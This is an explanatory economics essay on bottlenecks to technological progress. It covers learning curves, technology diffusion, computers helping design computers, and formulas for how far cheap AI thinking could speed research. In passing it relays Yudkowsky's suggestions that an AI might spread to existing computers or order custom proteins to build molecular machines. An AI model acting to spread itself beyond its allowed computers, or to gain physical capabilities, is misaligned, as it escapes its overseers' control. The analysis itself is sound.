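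Hanlon's case also counts against the view that sales alone drive invention. Patents on these machines rose while the mills had much less cotton to spin. The ideas came within a few years of the shock, so inventors who understood cotton machinery must already have been available. Until then, they had had little reason to work on machines for Indian cotton.

### Direction and total

People often confuse the claim that demand steers invention towards some products and away from others with the claim that more demand raises the total amount of invention. Suppose a country has 100 inventors and the market for heart drugs doubles. If ten inventors switch from antibiotics to heart drugs, demand has changed what they invent, but the total amount of invention may be the same.

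The evidence that prices and demand steer research toward particular technologies is strong. Acemoglu and Linn, like Hanlon, compare some technologies with others over the same years, and demographic change and war make good natural experiments. But such comparisons can't measure the effect on the total amount of research. When Acemoglu and Linn compare drug categories within a period, anything that raises or lowers research in all categories at once drops out of the comparison. Part of the increase in drugs for the middle-aged may have come from research diverted from drugs for the young.

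Some evidence supports the second claim. Kenneth Sokoloff (1988) studied American patents from 1790 to 1846 and found that patents per person rose quickly in counties that gained access to a navigable river or canal, which let local people sell to distant customers. Inventors can't merely have switched between products, because the counties' overall patenting rose. But canals also carried people and news, and some inventors may have moved to the newly connected counties. In Schmookler's records, patents also rose and fell with the economy as a whole, though research funding and the number of engineers did too.

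Across a whole economy, the effect of demand on total research depends on how easily the number of researchers can grow. Austan Goolsbee (1998) found that when the US government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher pay for the scientists and engineers already doing it, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautics. He concluded that ignoring this could make research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. Training a physicist takes years, so in the short run extra demand mostly raises the pay of existing physicists. Demand then determines what they work on, but the supply of trained people limits total research.

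## Production experience and the spread of new technology

Once a new technology works, makers still have to learn to produce it cheaply and customers have to adopt it. Faster thinking might not speed up either stage much, but both involve problems that somebody has to solve.

### The learning curve

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building a given model of aircraft fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. The relationship is called Wright's law or the learning curve:

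cost per unit = c × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit, Z is cumulative production (the number of units made so far), and b determines how fast the cost falls. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Z cuts the cost by 20%. If the first machine costs $1,000, the second costs $800 and the fourth costs $640. After ten doublings, the 1,024th machine costs $1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $107.

Each doubling of cumulative production requires as many units as were made before it. A factory that makes 100 machines every year completes its first doubling, from 100 to 200, in one year, but its tenth doubling would take 512 years. Costs therefore keep falling quickly only if production grows, which requires customers, factories and materials. If production experience causes the fall in cost, thinking alone can't replace that experience.

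The economist William Nordhaus objected in 2014 that the same pattern can appear when experience has no effect. Suppose discoveries in other industries cut a product's cost and price by 3% a year, however many units its makers produce. If demand grows by 5% a year, plus 1% for each 1% fall in price, production grows by about 8% a year. Cumulative production then doubles roughly every nine years, and cost falls by about 24% with each doubling, which would look like a learning curve on a chart.

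If production and research both grow steadily, adding research to the formula doesn't separate their effects on cost. Suppose that cumulative production rises by 10% a year, research effort rises by 5% and the cost falls by 5%. The decline could come entirely from production, with an elasticity of −0.5, entirely from research, with an elasticity of −1, or from any mixture of the two. Separating the effects requires a period when production changed abruptly.

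### American war production

During the Second World War, American defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed at the front rather than what had become cheap. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used these orders as a natural experiment in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*. Production of one model of Ford armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling after the peak, which suggests that they depended more on the total number built than on monthly output.

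They estimated how much costs fell with cumulative production and how much they fell with the passage of time alone.

| Measure of cost | Number of series | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Fall per month from time alone | Share of total decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Cost per unit of military products | 523 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
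| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered in roughly similar proportions. The contract prices are the weakest part of the evidence. The 7% figure could be due to chance, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend.

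The results are good evidence that large orders can make a product cheaper. They are much weaker evidence of why, because Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research figures for each product. If companies did more research on the products they made most, part of the apparent effect of experience was due to research. "Time" includes anything that lowered costs regardless of production, such as better machines from other industries, so its effect can't be equated with the effect of thinking.

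### How much the Liberty shipyards learned

American yards built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, in large numbers during the Second World War. The hours of work per ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed this to learning. But a yard that installs better equipment during production will also need fewer hours per ship, even if its workers learn nothing.

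Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, used National Archives records to account for the yards' investment in equipment, which considerably changed the estimated rate of learning. Lafond and colleagues summarize his work as finding that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from additional capital. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the gain by letting quality decline.

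Some learning happens without new equipment. In a 1962 paper on learning by doing, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour worked rose about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. The total gain of roughly 35% was worthwhile, but far smaller than the falls in cost that people usually use learning curves to explain.

### What made solar panels cheap

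Since the 1970s the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity. To find out why, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an engineering formula for the cost of a silicon panel. They applied it to data from 1980, 2001 and 2012 and calculated how much each change had contributed. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars.

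| Change | Main cause, in their judgement | Share of the fall in cost, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels convert more of the sunlight | Research | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | Half research, half larger scale | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | Chip industry, then larger scale | 16% |
| Less silicon per panel | Research | 14% |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon in a panel) | Research | 11% |
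| Larger factories | Larger scale | 11% |
| Fewer faulty wafers, cells and panels | Learning by doing | 7% |
| Other factory costs | Unclear | −4% |

By this count, research accounted for 59% of the fall, larger scale for 22% and learning by doing for only 7%. In this case, cumulative production mostly rose alongside research and factory size, so a smooth learning curve doesn't mean that practice on the production line made the product cheaper.

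The shares depend on how Kavlak and colleagues classified each change. They counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning if it came from routine manufacturing. Workers may have contributed to some of the savings in silicon, which would raise the share for learning. Research also involved growing crystals and testing new ways of cutting them, so the 59% covers more than thinking.

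Larger factories became a more important source of savings in making solar panels over time. A typical factory could make one megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. Larger factories accounted for 8% of the fall in cost before 2001 and 36% afterwards. More thinking could have improved the design of these factories, but manufacturers still needed capital to build them and buyers for 1,000 megawatts of panels a year.

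In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap*, Green (2019) objects that this method leaves out chance meetings between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. The method can show that better efficiency saved $6.30 a watt, but not whether anyone else would have achieved this if a few particular researchers had chosen other careers.

### Hybrid corn

Even a cheap and useful product can take years to spread. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing different lines of the plant, yields about 15% to 20% more than the older varieties. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s, but much earlier in some places than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each area:

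share = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

K is the ceiling the share approaches, b is the speed of the change, a sets the starting date, and t is time in years. Griliches explained much of the variation in K, b and a by how profitable the new seed was for farmers and for the companies that sold it.

Hybrids covered a tenth of the corn land in parts of Iowa by 1936, but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama until after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas with the most corn, and most of the public research stations in the South had produced little. Much of the apparent slowness in adoption therefore came from a lack of suitable hybrids,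 which the small southern market had given breeders less reason to develop.

Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. On land that yielded 50 bushels an acre, a hybrid added 7.5 to 10 bushels, but on land that yielded 20 it added only 3 or 4. When the adoption rate, b, is 1, hybrids' share of planting rises from 12% to 88% in four years, and when b is 0.5 it takes eight. Seed shortages rarely held farmers back after the first few years.

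Even in Iowa, most farmers first tried hybrid seed on a small part of their land because they doubted the claims made for it. They could compare only one harvest a year, no matter how hard they thought about it, and they noticed a large advantage sooner than a small one.

In the driest western parts of the Corn Belt, hybrid seed levelled off at 30% to 60% of the corn land because it wasn't profitable on the poorer fields, not because farmers were slow to understand the invention. Griliches accepted, though, that the effect of profit is hard to separate from other influences, since poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together.

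### Factories designed around one engine

Electric motors took much longer to spread, partly because factories had to change around them. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a vertical shaft that passed through every floor. This turned long horizontal shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from these down to the machines. According to Assembly Magazine's *Line Shafts and Belts*, machines had to stand parallel to the shafts, and running any part of the factory required engaging all the power.

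Devine (1983) reports that steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors provided about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Their share was less than 5% at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about the economist Paul David's work. It reached half around 1920, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". David's article made this delay famous and compared it with the slow economic payoff from computers.

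Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts. Buteau explains in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a lighter, single-story building, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

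Those who think human thinking was the main limit can reply that someone had to work out the new layouts, rewrite the routines and train the staff, which is all partly mental work. David similarly argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* that general-purpose technologies need many supporting innovations before they raise measured productivity. Some factories would surely have changed sooner if there had been far more planners and engineers.

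But engineers were debating the merits of separate motors around 1900, so the basic idea was available well before most factories used it. Owners also had working steam-powered factories that they were reluctant to scrap. Suppose factories last 40 years and owners replace a fortieth of them each year. Even if engineers had designed the ideal electric factory in 1884, half of all factories would still have run on steam in 1904. Motors reached half of capacity around 1920, so on this assumption waiting for old factories to wear out took 20 of the 36 years. That leaves at most 16 years for working out better designs, training electricians and making motors and power cheaper.

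The 40-year lifetime is only an illustration. A growing industry would adopt new designs faster because it builds additional factories as well as replacing old ones. Better thinking can also speed adoption if it produces a design that saves enough money to justify demolishing a factory early.

### Adoption lags across countries

A country can adopt a technology invented elsewhere without having to come up with the idea itself. Yet *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted new technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. The study covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, in areas such as transport, steel, electricity and medicine.

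Adoption lags varied widely. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average at 47 years and the standard deviation at 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18%. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the period, so the trend began long before computers. Differences in the timing of adoption seemed to explain at least a quarter of the gap in income per person between countries.

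Comin and Hobijn had no record of when each technology first arrived in each country, so they inferred the date from how its use grew later. They got precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* later extended the work to 31 technologies and found a similar average lag of 41 years.

Arrival is also only part of adoption, since a country may get its first telephones early and still have very few of them decades later. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri therefore estimate when a technology arrived separately from how intensively it was used. In their extension to 31 technologies, developing economies used a technology about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

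These lags rule out a shortage of original inventions as the reason poor countries lacked the technologies. They don't show that money was the reason, because a railway needs engineers who can adapt it to local conditions as well as capital. Cheap expertise might have shortened some of the lags considerably, but it would have done little for a country that couldn't afford rails.

### Whether slow adoption slows invention

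A long lag between invention and use delays the benefits of invention without necessarily reducing the rate at which they arrive. Suppose the world makes ten inventions a year and each comes into use 45 years later. If inventors start producing twenty a year, users see no difference for 45 years, but from then on they get twenty a year. In practice, use spreads gradually, so some of the extra benefit comes sooner.

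Adoption limits the rate of progress if users can handle only so many changes at once. A manufacturer that can afford to rebuild its factory only once every 20 years can't use a better layout every year. It would skip most new designs, and faster invention would help only by improving the design it finally chose.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because sales pay for further research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that government policies to expand the market for solar power caused about 60% of the fall in panel costs. This figure includes all the savings from larger scale and learning by doing, plus half of those from research, assuming that private companies did half of the effective research and did it because the market was growing. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be roughly 30%. The companies' researchers may have had plenty of ideas, but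 they would have had much less money to test them without customers.

Large sales also make research on manufacturing more worthwhile. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the chemical industry by Gavin Sinclair and colleagues (2000), which found the strongest link between costs and production in products that had their own research projects. Sinclair's group argued that a company gains more from improving a process it expects to use a lot. But Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee (2014) found that many technologies improved substantially before anyone sold them, so the early stages of invention can happen without customers.

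Users also discover faults that the designers missed, which Nathan Rosenberg called "learning by using". The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside. The metal failed after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, although de Havilland's tests had suggested that it would last far longer. A more careful engineer might have seen the flaw in de Havilland's tests, but nobody did until the two lost aircraft had each made about a thousand flights.

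## Computers that helped design computers

Computers took over calculation, which is part of researchers' thinking, and engineers used them to design better computers. Computing is therefore the clearest past case of a technology that did some of the thinking behind its own development. If thinking was the main limit on progress, automating calculation might have sped up both computing and the research that depended on computers.

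### The chip-design loop

Chip designers have to decide where each transistor goes and how to wire them together, and check that signals will arrive on time. They also simulate the chip before making it, because mistakes in finished chips are expensive. By 2013 Intel's largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors. An engineer who placed one every second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to place them all, so software does most of this work.

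Engineers design new chips with software that runs on an earlier generation of chips. Faster chips let the software test more designs and take over more of the engineers' work. This makes larger chips possible, which then run the next version of the software. Ramez Naam described this process at Intel in a 2010 article that Vinding quotes. He argues that Intel's engineers and computers together already form a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Yet the company's growth slowed as it got bigger, so self-improvement doesn't always lead to runaway growth.

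When computers help design better computers, progress accelerates only if each generation makes the next easier to design by more than the problems get harder. Moore's Law held for decades, and keeping that pace took both better design software and an 18-fold increase in research effort. Progress would surely have slowed without the software, but the software was not enough to accelerate it.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

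Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the pace at which computers helped design better computers depended on the human brains involved. People could invest the gains from farming, science and computers in more research, but they couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He calls Moore's Law "a function of the engineers", so engineers who think faster should produce a faster Moore's Law.

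In 2001 Yudkowsky put this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart showed computers improving at the same rate even after they became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's answer reversed cause and effect. He asks us to imagine minds that think a million times as fast as people, fitting a year of thought into 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still took 18 months to design the next computer.

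He illustrates the idea with a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and programs running on those computers then replace the engineers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 because the programs now run twice as fast, and the third takes 4.5. The total approaches 36 months, by which time computers would be infinitely fast.

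The same argument works if the engineers speed up continuously instead of once per generation. With v as the speed of computers compared with the start and t as time in months, human engineers produce ordinary exponential growth:

growth of v per month = r × v

Here r is about 0.0385, which gives a doubling every 18 months. Engineers who think v times as fast multiply the right-hand side by v again:

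growth of v per month = r × v × v, so v = 1/(1 − r × t)

The speed now becomes infinite when t reaches 1/r, or about 26 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe these numbers, since physical limits would intervene, but he takes them as a hint that research would go much faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking.

The argument still works if chips keep getting harder to design at the rate they did in the past. If an 18-fold rise in effort produced about 21 doublings, each doubling took roughly 15% more effort than the one before. Adding this to the first calculation lengthens the total from 36 months to about 42. For rising difficulty to stop the acceleration, it would have to grow much faster than it did in the past. Yudkowsky says it would be a strange coincidence if that happened just as machines took over the research.

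### The factory in the loop

The calculation leaves out manufacturing. Chipmakers start with thin slices of very pure silicon. Lithography machines use light to print the pattern of each layer of circuits, and other machines add material or etch it away. These steps can take weeks or months for each slice. The most advanced lithography machines cost well over $100 million each, and a leading-edge factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build.

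Suppose that each 18-month generation takes 12 months of thinking and six months of building and production, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

| Generation | Human engineers | Faster engineers, no physical work | Faster engineers, six months of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 18 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Third | 18 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
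| Fourth | 18 months | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| First ten together | 15 years | 3 years | 7 years |

With the physical work included, computer speed never becomes infinite. Each generation eventually takes just over six months, so progress is about three times as fast as it was originally. Computers would still become about four times as fast every year. The six-month figure is only an illustration, and companies can design one generation while building the factory for another. But any fixed delay that the next generation has to wait for limits the pace.

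Money and demand also matter to progress in chips. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, although more slowly than the power of its chips. A company can justify a factory costing billions only if it expects to sell a great many chips. If faster chips stopped being much more useful to customers, Moore's Law could end even if engineers knew how to continue it.

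Yudkowsky largely accepts that factories are slow. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion, partly because he thought an AI would gain more quickly by improving its algorithms or spreading to existing computers. This shifts the argument from chips to software, where physical work takes up less of each cycle of improvement.

He also argues that past equipment may have been slow because nobody had much reason to speed it up. A robot that could run experiments a thousand times as fast as people could think of them would have been little use. With faster thinkers, investment in faster equipment would increase, though he concedes that such equipment takes time to build.

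Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might bypass large factories. If it could predict protein structures by thought alone, it could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines. He thought this technology would probably follow soon after structure prediction. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, now predicts the structures of natural proteins very well, but molecular factories have not followed. That counts against his guess about the timing, but it doesn't show what a much more capable AI could do, because designing a working molecular machine is harder than predicting a protein's shape.

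### Engelbart's laboratory

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about self-improving technology in blog posts from late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that this can form a cycle in which the last tool helps to improve the first. Progress can be unusually fast when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, but these bursts usually run out. By his count, at most three bursts in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

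His test case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. In 1968 they showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the first mouse most people had seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents.

The tools Engelbart's team built don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools, though it seemed well placed to race ahead this way if a small group could. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a visit to the future to see modern software would have made much difference. He argues that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community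 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the speed at which a group's output becomes an input to its next round of work was what mattered, and that this explained why human brains had transformed the world and Engelbart's team had not. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't make the engineer using it smarter. Hanson saw no reason why AI systems should build on their own successes more than human teams with good tools do.

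Engelbart's failure fits both views. His team improved the tools around human thinking without replacing the thinking, so Yudkowsky's theory doesn't predict a takeoff. The project also lost its funding, which makes it a poor test of how far the team could have gone. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer. Machines could supply many of these insights if they came mainly from careful thought, but some come from watching how thousands of customers use a product, and machines couldn't get those any faster than customers used the product.

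The two also disagreed about how to use history. Hanson preferred to extend patterns that people have measured many times, and distrusted theories built for a situation nobody has seen. Yudkowsky compared this to a mistake in economics. Economists had found that inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions, but the relationship shifted once policymakers tried to exploit it, because people changed their expectations. A steady Moore's Law might become just as unreliable a guide once the engineers behind it change. This is a good reason not to extend the old trend mechanically, but we can't use it to estimate how large the change would be.

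### When universities got their first computers

The spread of computers through universities gives better evidence of what happens when one kind of thinking becomes abundant. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, compiled records of 2,200 computers at 184 American research universities. The number of calculations a computer could do per second rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. But researchers could generally use a computer only if their own university had one, and a UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in today's money.

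Similar universities therefore got their first computers years apart, and the timing often depended on grants or donations. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, while the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. The last of the 184 universities got its first computer in 1969.

Aldighieri and Malpassi measured how much each academic subject relied on manual or mechanical calculation in 1940–44, before digital computers existed. They then tested whether the gap between calculation-heavy subjects and others at the same university widened once a computer arrived, using universities still waiting for one as the comparison group. Within ten years, calculation-heavy subjects published about 15% more papers than the others in the physical sciences and 10% more in the social sciences. Citations per paper rose by 22% and 32%, respectively.

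Unlike electric motors in factories, computers produced these gains within years, because many researchers already knew what they wanted to calculate. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for forecasting the weather with equations, but the arithmetic was impractical by hand. Jule Charney and colleagues used the ENIAC computer to make the first successful forecast of this kind in 1950. In 1958 John Kendrew used a computer at Cambridge to work out the first three-dimensional structure of a protein, which nobody could have calculated by hand.

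Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that a lack of tools, rather than ideas, had been holding these fields back. But calculation was mental work, and large projects employed teams of people to do it before computers, a form of research capital, took it over. The same evidence therefore supports the view that thinking limited progress in these fields, if thinking includes routine arithmetic as well as insight.

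The gains were modest compared with the increase in calculation speed. In subjects that ranked near the top for reliance on calculation, computers raised the number of papers by about 31% and citations per paper by 51%, so total citations roughly doubled. ENIAC was about 1,000 times as fast as earlier machines. If a university's first computer brought a similar speedup, 10% faster calculation went with only about 0.4% more papers and 1% more total citations (elasticities of about 0.04 and 0.1). The true response may have been larger at first, since many people shared each machine and extra speed probably brought diminishing benefits.

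Subjects near the bottom of the ranking also published about 17% more papers. Some of these subjects may have found new uses for computers, but universities that installed a computer may also have been growing for other reasons. More papers don't necessarily mean more technology. Aldighieri and Malpassi report in their slides that patents were no more likely to cite papers that used or mentioned computers than to cite other papers.

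### Millions of photographs

Easier calculation can also create more work for people. From the 1950s, particle physicists used bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which fast-moving particles leave visible trails. *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (Galison, 1992) describes how these chambers "buried physicists" in thousands and eventually millions of photographs. Computers helped to measure the trails and identify the particles that made them, but physicists still had to decide which events were worth studying and what they meant.

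The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"*, uses particle physics to show how much computing can change research. In Benjamin Jones's summary of the argument, computing transformed important parts of the research, but people still perform a large share of the tasks that matter. One reason is that a new instrument or program can create new tasks. Flanagan, writing for the OECD, notes that automated gene sequencing produced so much data that it created a new discipline, bioinformatics. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, separate teams run detectors of different designs so that they can check one another's observations.

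Automation can succeed even when it creates new tasks. Physicists who can examine millions of collisions can look for much rarer events than they could with a few thousand. But their own work doesn't shrink in proportion to the time the computer saves, so thinking can remain a limit even after machines take over much of it.

Particle physics also has a physical limit. Yudkowsky grants that the cost and delay of building accelerators seem to hold the field back more than slow thinking does. Smarter physicists might learn more from existing data, but he sees no obvious way that faster thinking alone would speed up the field. A field can therefore lack both people to interpret its data and machines to produce more.

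### Cheap arithmetic and cheap judgement

Chad Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that today's desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but the people using them are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This fits Benjamin Jones's example of inverting a matrix by hand.

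This is strong evidence against the idea that making any one important mental task nearly effortless will transform research. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if most mental tasks became much easier. If calculation once took up a tenth of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would speed up the work by only 11%. That would be true even if the rest of the time also went on thinking, so other mental tasks can limit the pace of research just as physical ones can.

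Vinding adds that growth has been slowing in the world economy and in computer hardware, even as computers have taken on more of the work. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. By the early 2020s the fastest supercomputer was about a tenth as fast as it would have been if the trend from 1993 to 2013 had continued. The speed at which processors carry out one step after another largely stopped rising in 2004, although engineers kept fitting more transistors on each chip.

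These trends are evidence against the idea that each new mental ability in machines will speed up growth. But they don't show how fast economies would have grown without computers, and other things changed over the same period, including population growth and the difficulty of finding new ideas. The slowdown in hardware is more informative, because chip designers had the best software and a huge market but still ran into physical problems such as heat. Even there, people still chose the designs and interpreted the tests.

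Yudkowsky also infers from laboratory schedules that slow human brains, rather than slow instruments, limit most fields. Many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, while accelerators and large telescopes run on tight schedules around the clock. His inference is plausible where a valuable instrument sits idle while a scientist works out what to try next. But technicians need sleep too, and a laboratory may leave a cheap microscope unused overnight because staffing it would cost more than buying a second one. Some experiments also continue overnight without staff, since cell cultures keep growing.

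## How much faster progress goes when only thinking gets cheaper

Thinking has never become nearly free across a whole field of research, so economists use formulas to estimate how much that would speed up progress. Their estimates range from a modest gain to a speedup without limit, depending mainly on how well thinking can substitute for equipment, materials and hands-on work.

### A formula for thinking and everything else

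The usual choice is the constant-elasticity formula:

speed of progress = [a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

T is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and E is the amount of everything else. T, E and the speed of progress all equal 1 today. The weight a is thinking's share of research spending today. The exponent ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. "Constant elasticity" means that σ stays the same however large T and E become.

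Suppose a is 2/3, roughly labour's share of research spending, and σ is 1/2. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes:

speed of progress = 1 / [2/(3T) + 1/(3E)]

This formula describes a twelve-month project with eight months of thinking and four months of experiments. If thinking becomes unlimited, the first term in the brackets becomes zero and the speed is 3 × E. With the same equipment as before, the project takes four months, so progress is three times as fast.

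Free thinking also frees money, however. A laboratory that used to spend $2 million on thinking and $1 million on everything else can now spend all $3 million on everything else. That triples E, so progress becomes nine times as fast. For other values of a and σ, the ceilings are:

other inputs fixed: [1/(1 − a)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

money re-spent on other inputs: [1/(1 − a)]^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 2/3, the exponents are 2 and 3, so the ceilings are 9 and 27. As σ approaches 1, both exponents grow without limit, and so do the ceilings. When σ equals 1, there is no ceiling. The formula becomes the geometric average T^a × E^(1 − a), and a thousandfold increase in thinking makes progress 100 times as fast.

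| σ | Other inputs | Speed with thinking 10 times as cheap | 100 times as cheap | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Fixed | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 1/2 | Money re-spent | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2/3 | Fixed | 3.4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 2/3 | Money re-spent | 3.8 | 9.2 | 27 |
| 1 | Either | 4.6 | 22 | No ceiling |

The choice of σ matters little if thinking becomes only ten times as cheap, because progress is then between 2.5 and 4.6 times as fast for all the values considered. The choice matters far more if thinking becomes thousands of times as cheap.

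The ceilings also depend on thinking's share of spending, and labour's two-thirds includes a lot of hands-on work. If thinking accounts for one-third of spending, the ceilings for σ = 1/2 fall from 3 and 9 to 1.5 and 2.25.

The assumption of fixed equipment better fits the first months after thinking gets cheap, while the assumption of re-spending better fits later years. But the ceiling of 9 assumes that laboratories can triple their other inputs at today's prices. One laboratory could do that, but if every laboratory tried at once, electron microscopes and trained technicians would become scarce and expensive.

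### How many tasks machines can do

Benjamin Jones divides research into many tasks instead of two inputs. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do some. The speedup then depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how good machines are at them, and a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), which is related to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − θ). A θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 1/2, and a θ of −1/2 to a σ of 2/3. In his model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget where it does the most good and takes prices as given. Jones considers the assumption about prices reasonable because research is only about 3% of the economy.

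Most of his examples set θ at −1 and assume that one-third of spending initially goes to everything other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at all the work this third now pays for, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI can't replace a building or a particle accelerator. If AI could do only half of that work, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Machines can also take over more tasks without getting any better. Suppose they do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. If they did the other half equally well, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast, because machines are already much cheaper than people at the tasks they do.

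The speedups become large only when machines both improve and take over most of what people do. Jones calculates that progress would be four times as fast if unlimited machines took over a quarter of human research tasks, and 225 times as fast if they took over 90%. He gets 225 by assuming that all existing research capital, including telescopes, laboratory animals and buildings, becomes infinitely productive along with the AI. The last column below applies his formula but leaves the productivity of existing capital unchanged.

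| Human research tasks that machines take over | Speed if all machines become unlimited | Speed if only the newly automated work becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 225 | 6.25 |
| All | No ceiling | 9 |

The last column is closer to a world in which only thinking gets cheaper. Even completely automating human research work speeds up progress only ninefold in that case.

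Jones also asks what a tenfold speedup, his definition of transformative AI, would require. With θ at −1, it is possible only if machines take over at least about half of human research tasks, however brilliant they are. If they take over 60%, their productivity has to rise about 100-fold, but at 80% a tenfold rise is enough. Once machines are very good, giving them more kinds of work therefore speeds up progress much more than improving them at the work they already do.

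The share of tasks AI could take over varies by field. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes scenarios by the economist Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI does all the nonphysical work in research. In these scenarios, scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. If σ is 1/2 and equipment is fixed, the two-input formula would put thinking's share of the work at 50% where output doubles and 93% where it rises 15-fold.

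Smaller speedups would still matter a lot. Jones points out that living standards have changed beyond recognition since 1870, with productivity growing about 1.8% a year. Over 150 years, that rate multiplies productivity by about 15, while 2.6% growth would multiply it by nearly 50.

### Where the bottleneck estimate comes from

The main direct estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. For each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, they estimated how a team's results depended on its members. They found θ below 0 in every field and close to −1 in the median field. If two researchers would score 1 and 9 on their own, an ordinary average gives the pair a score of 5, but a θ of −1 gives 1.8 because the weaker partner counts for far more than the stronger one.

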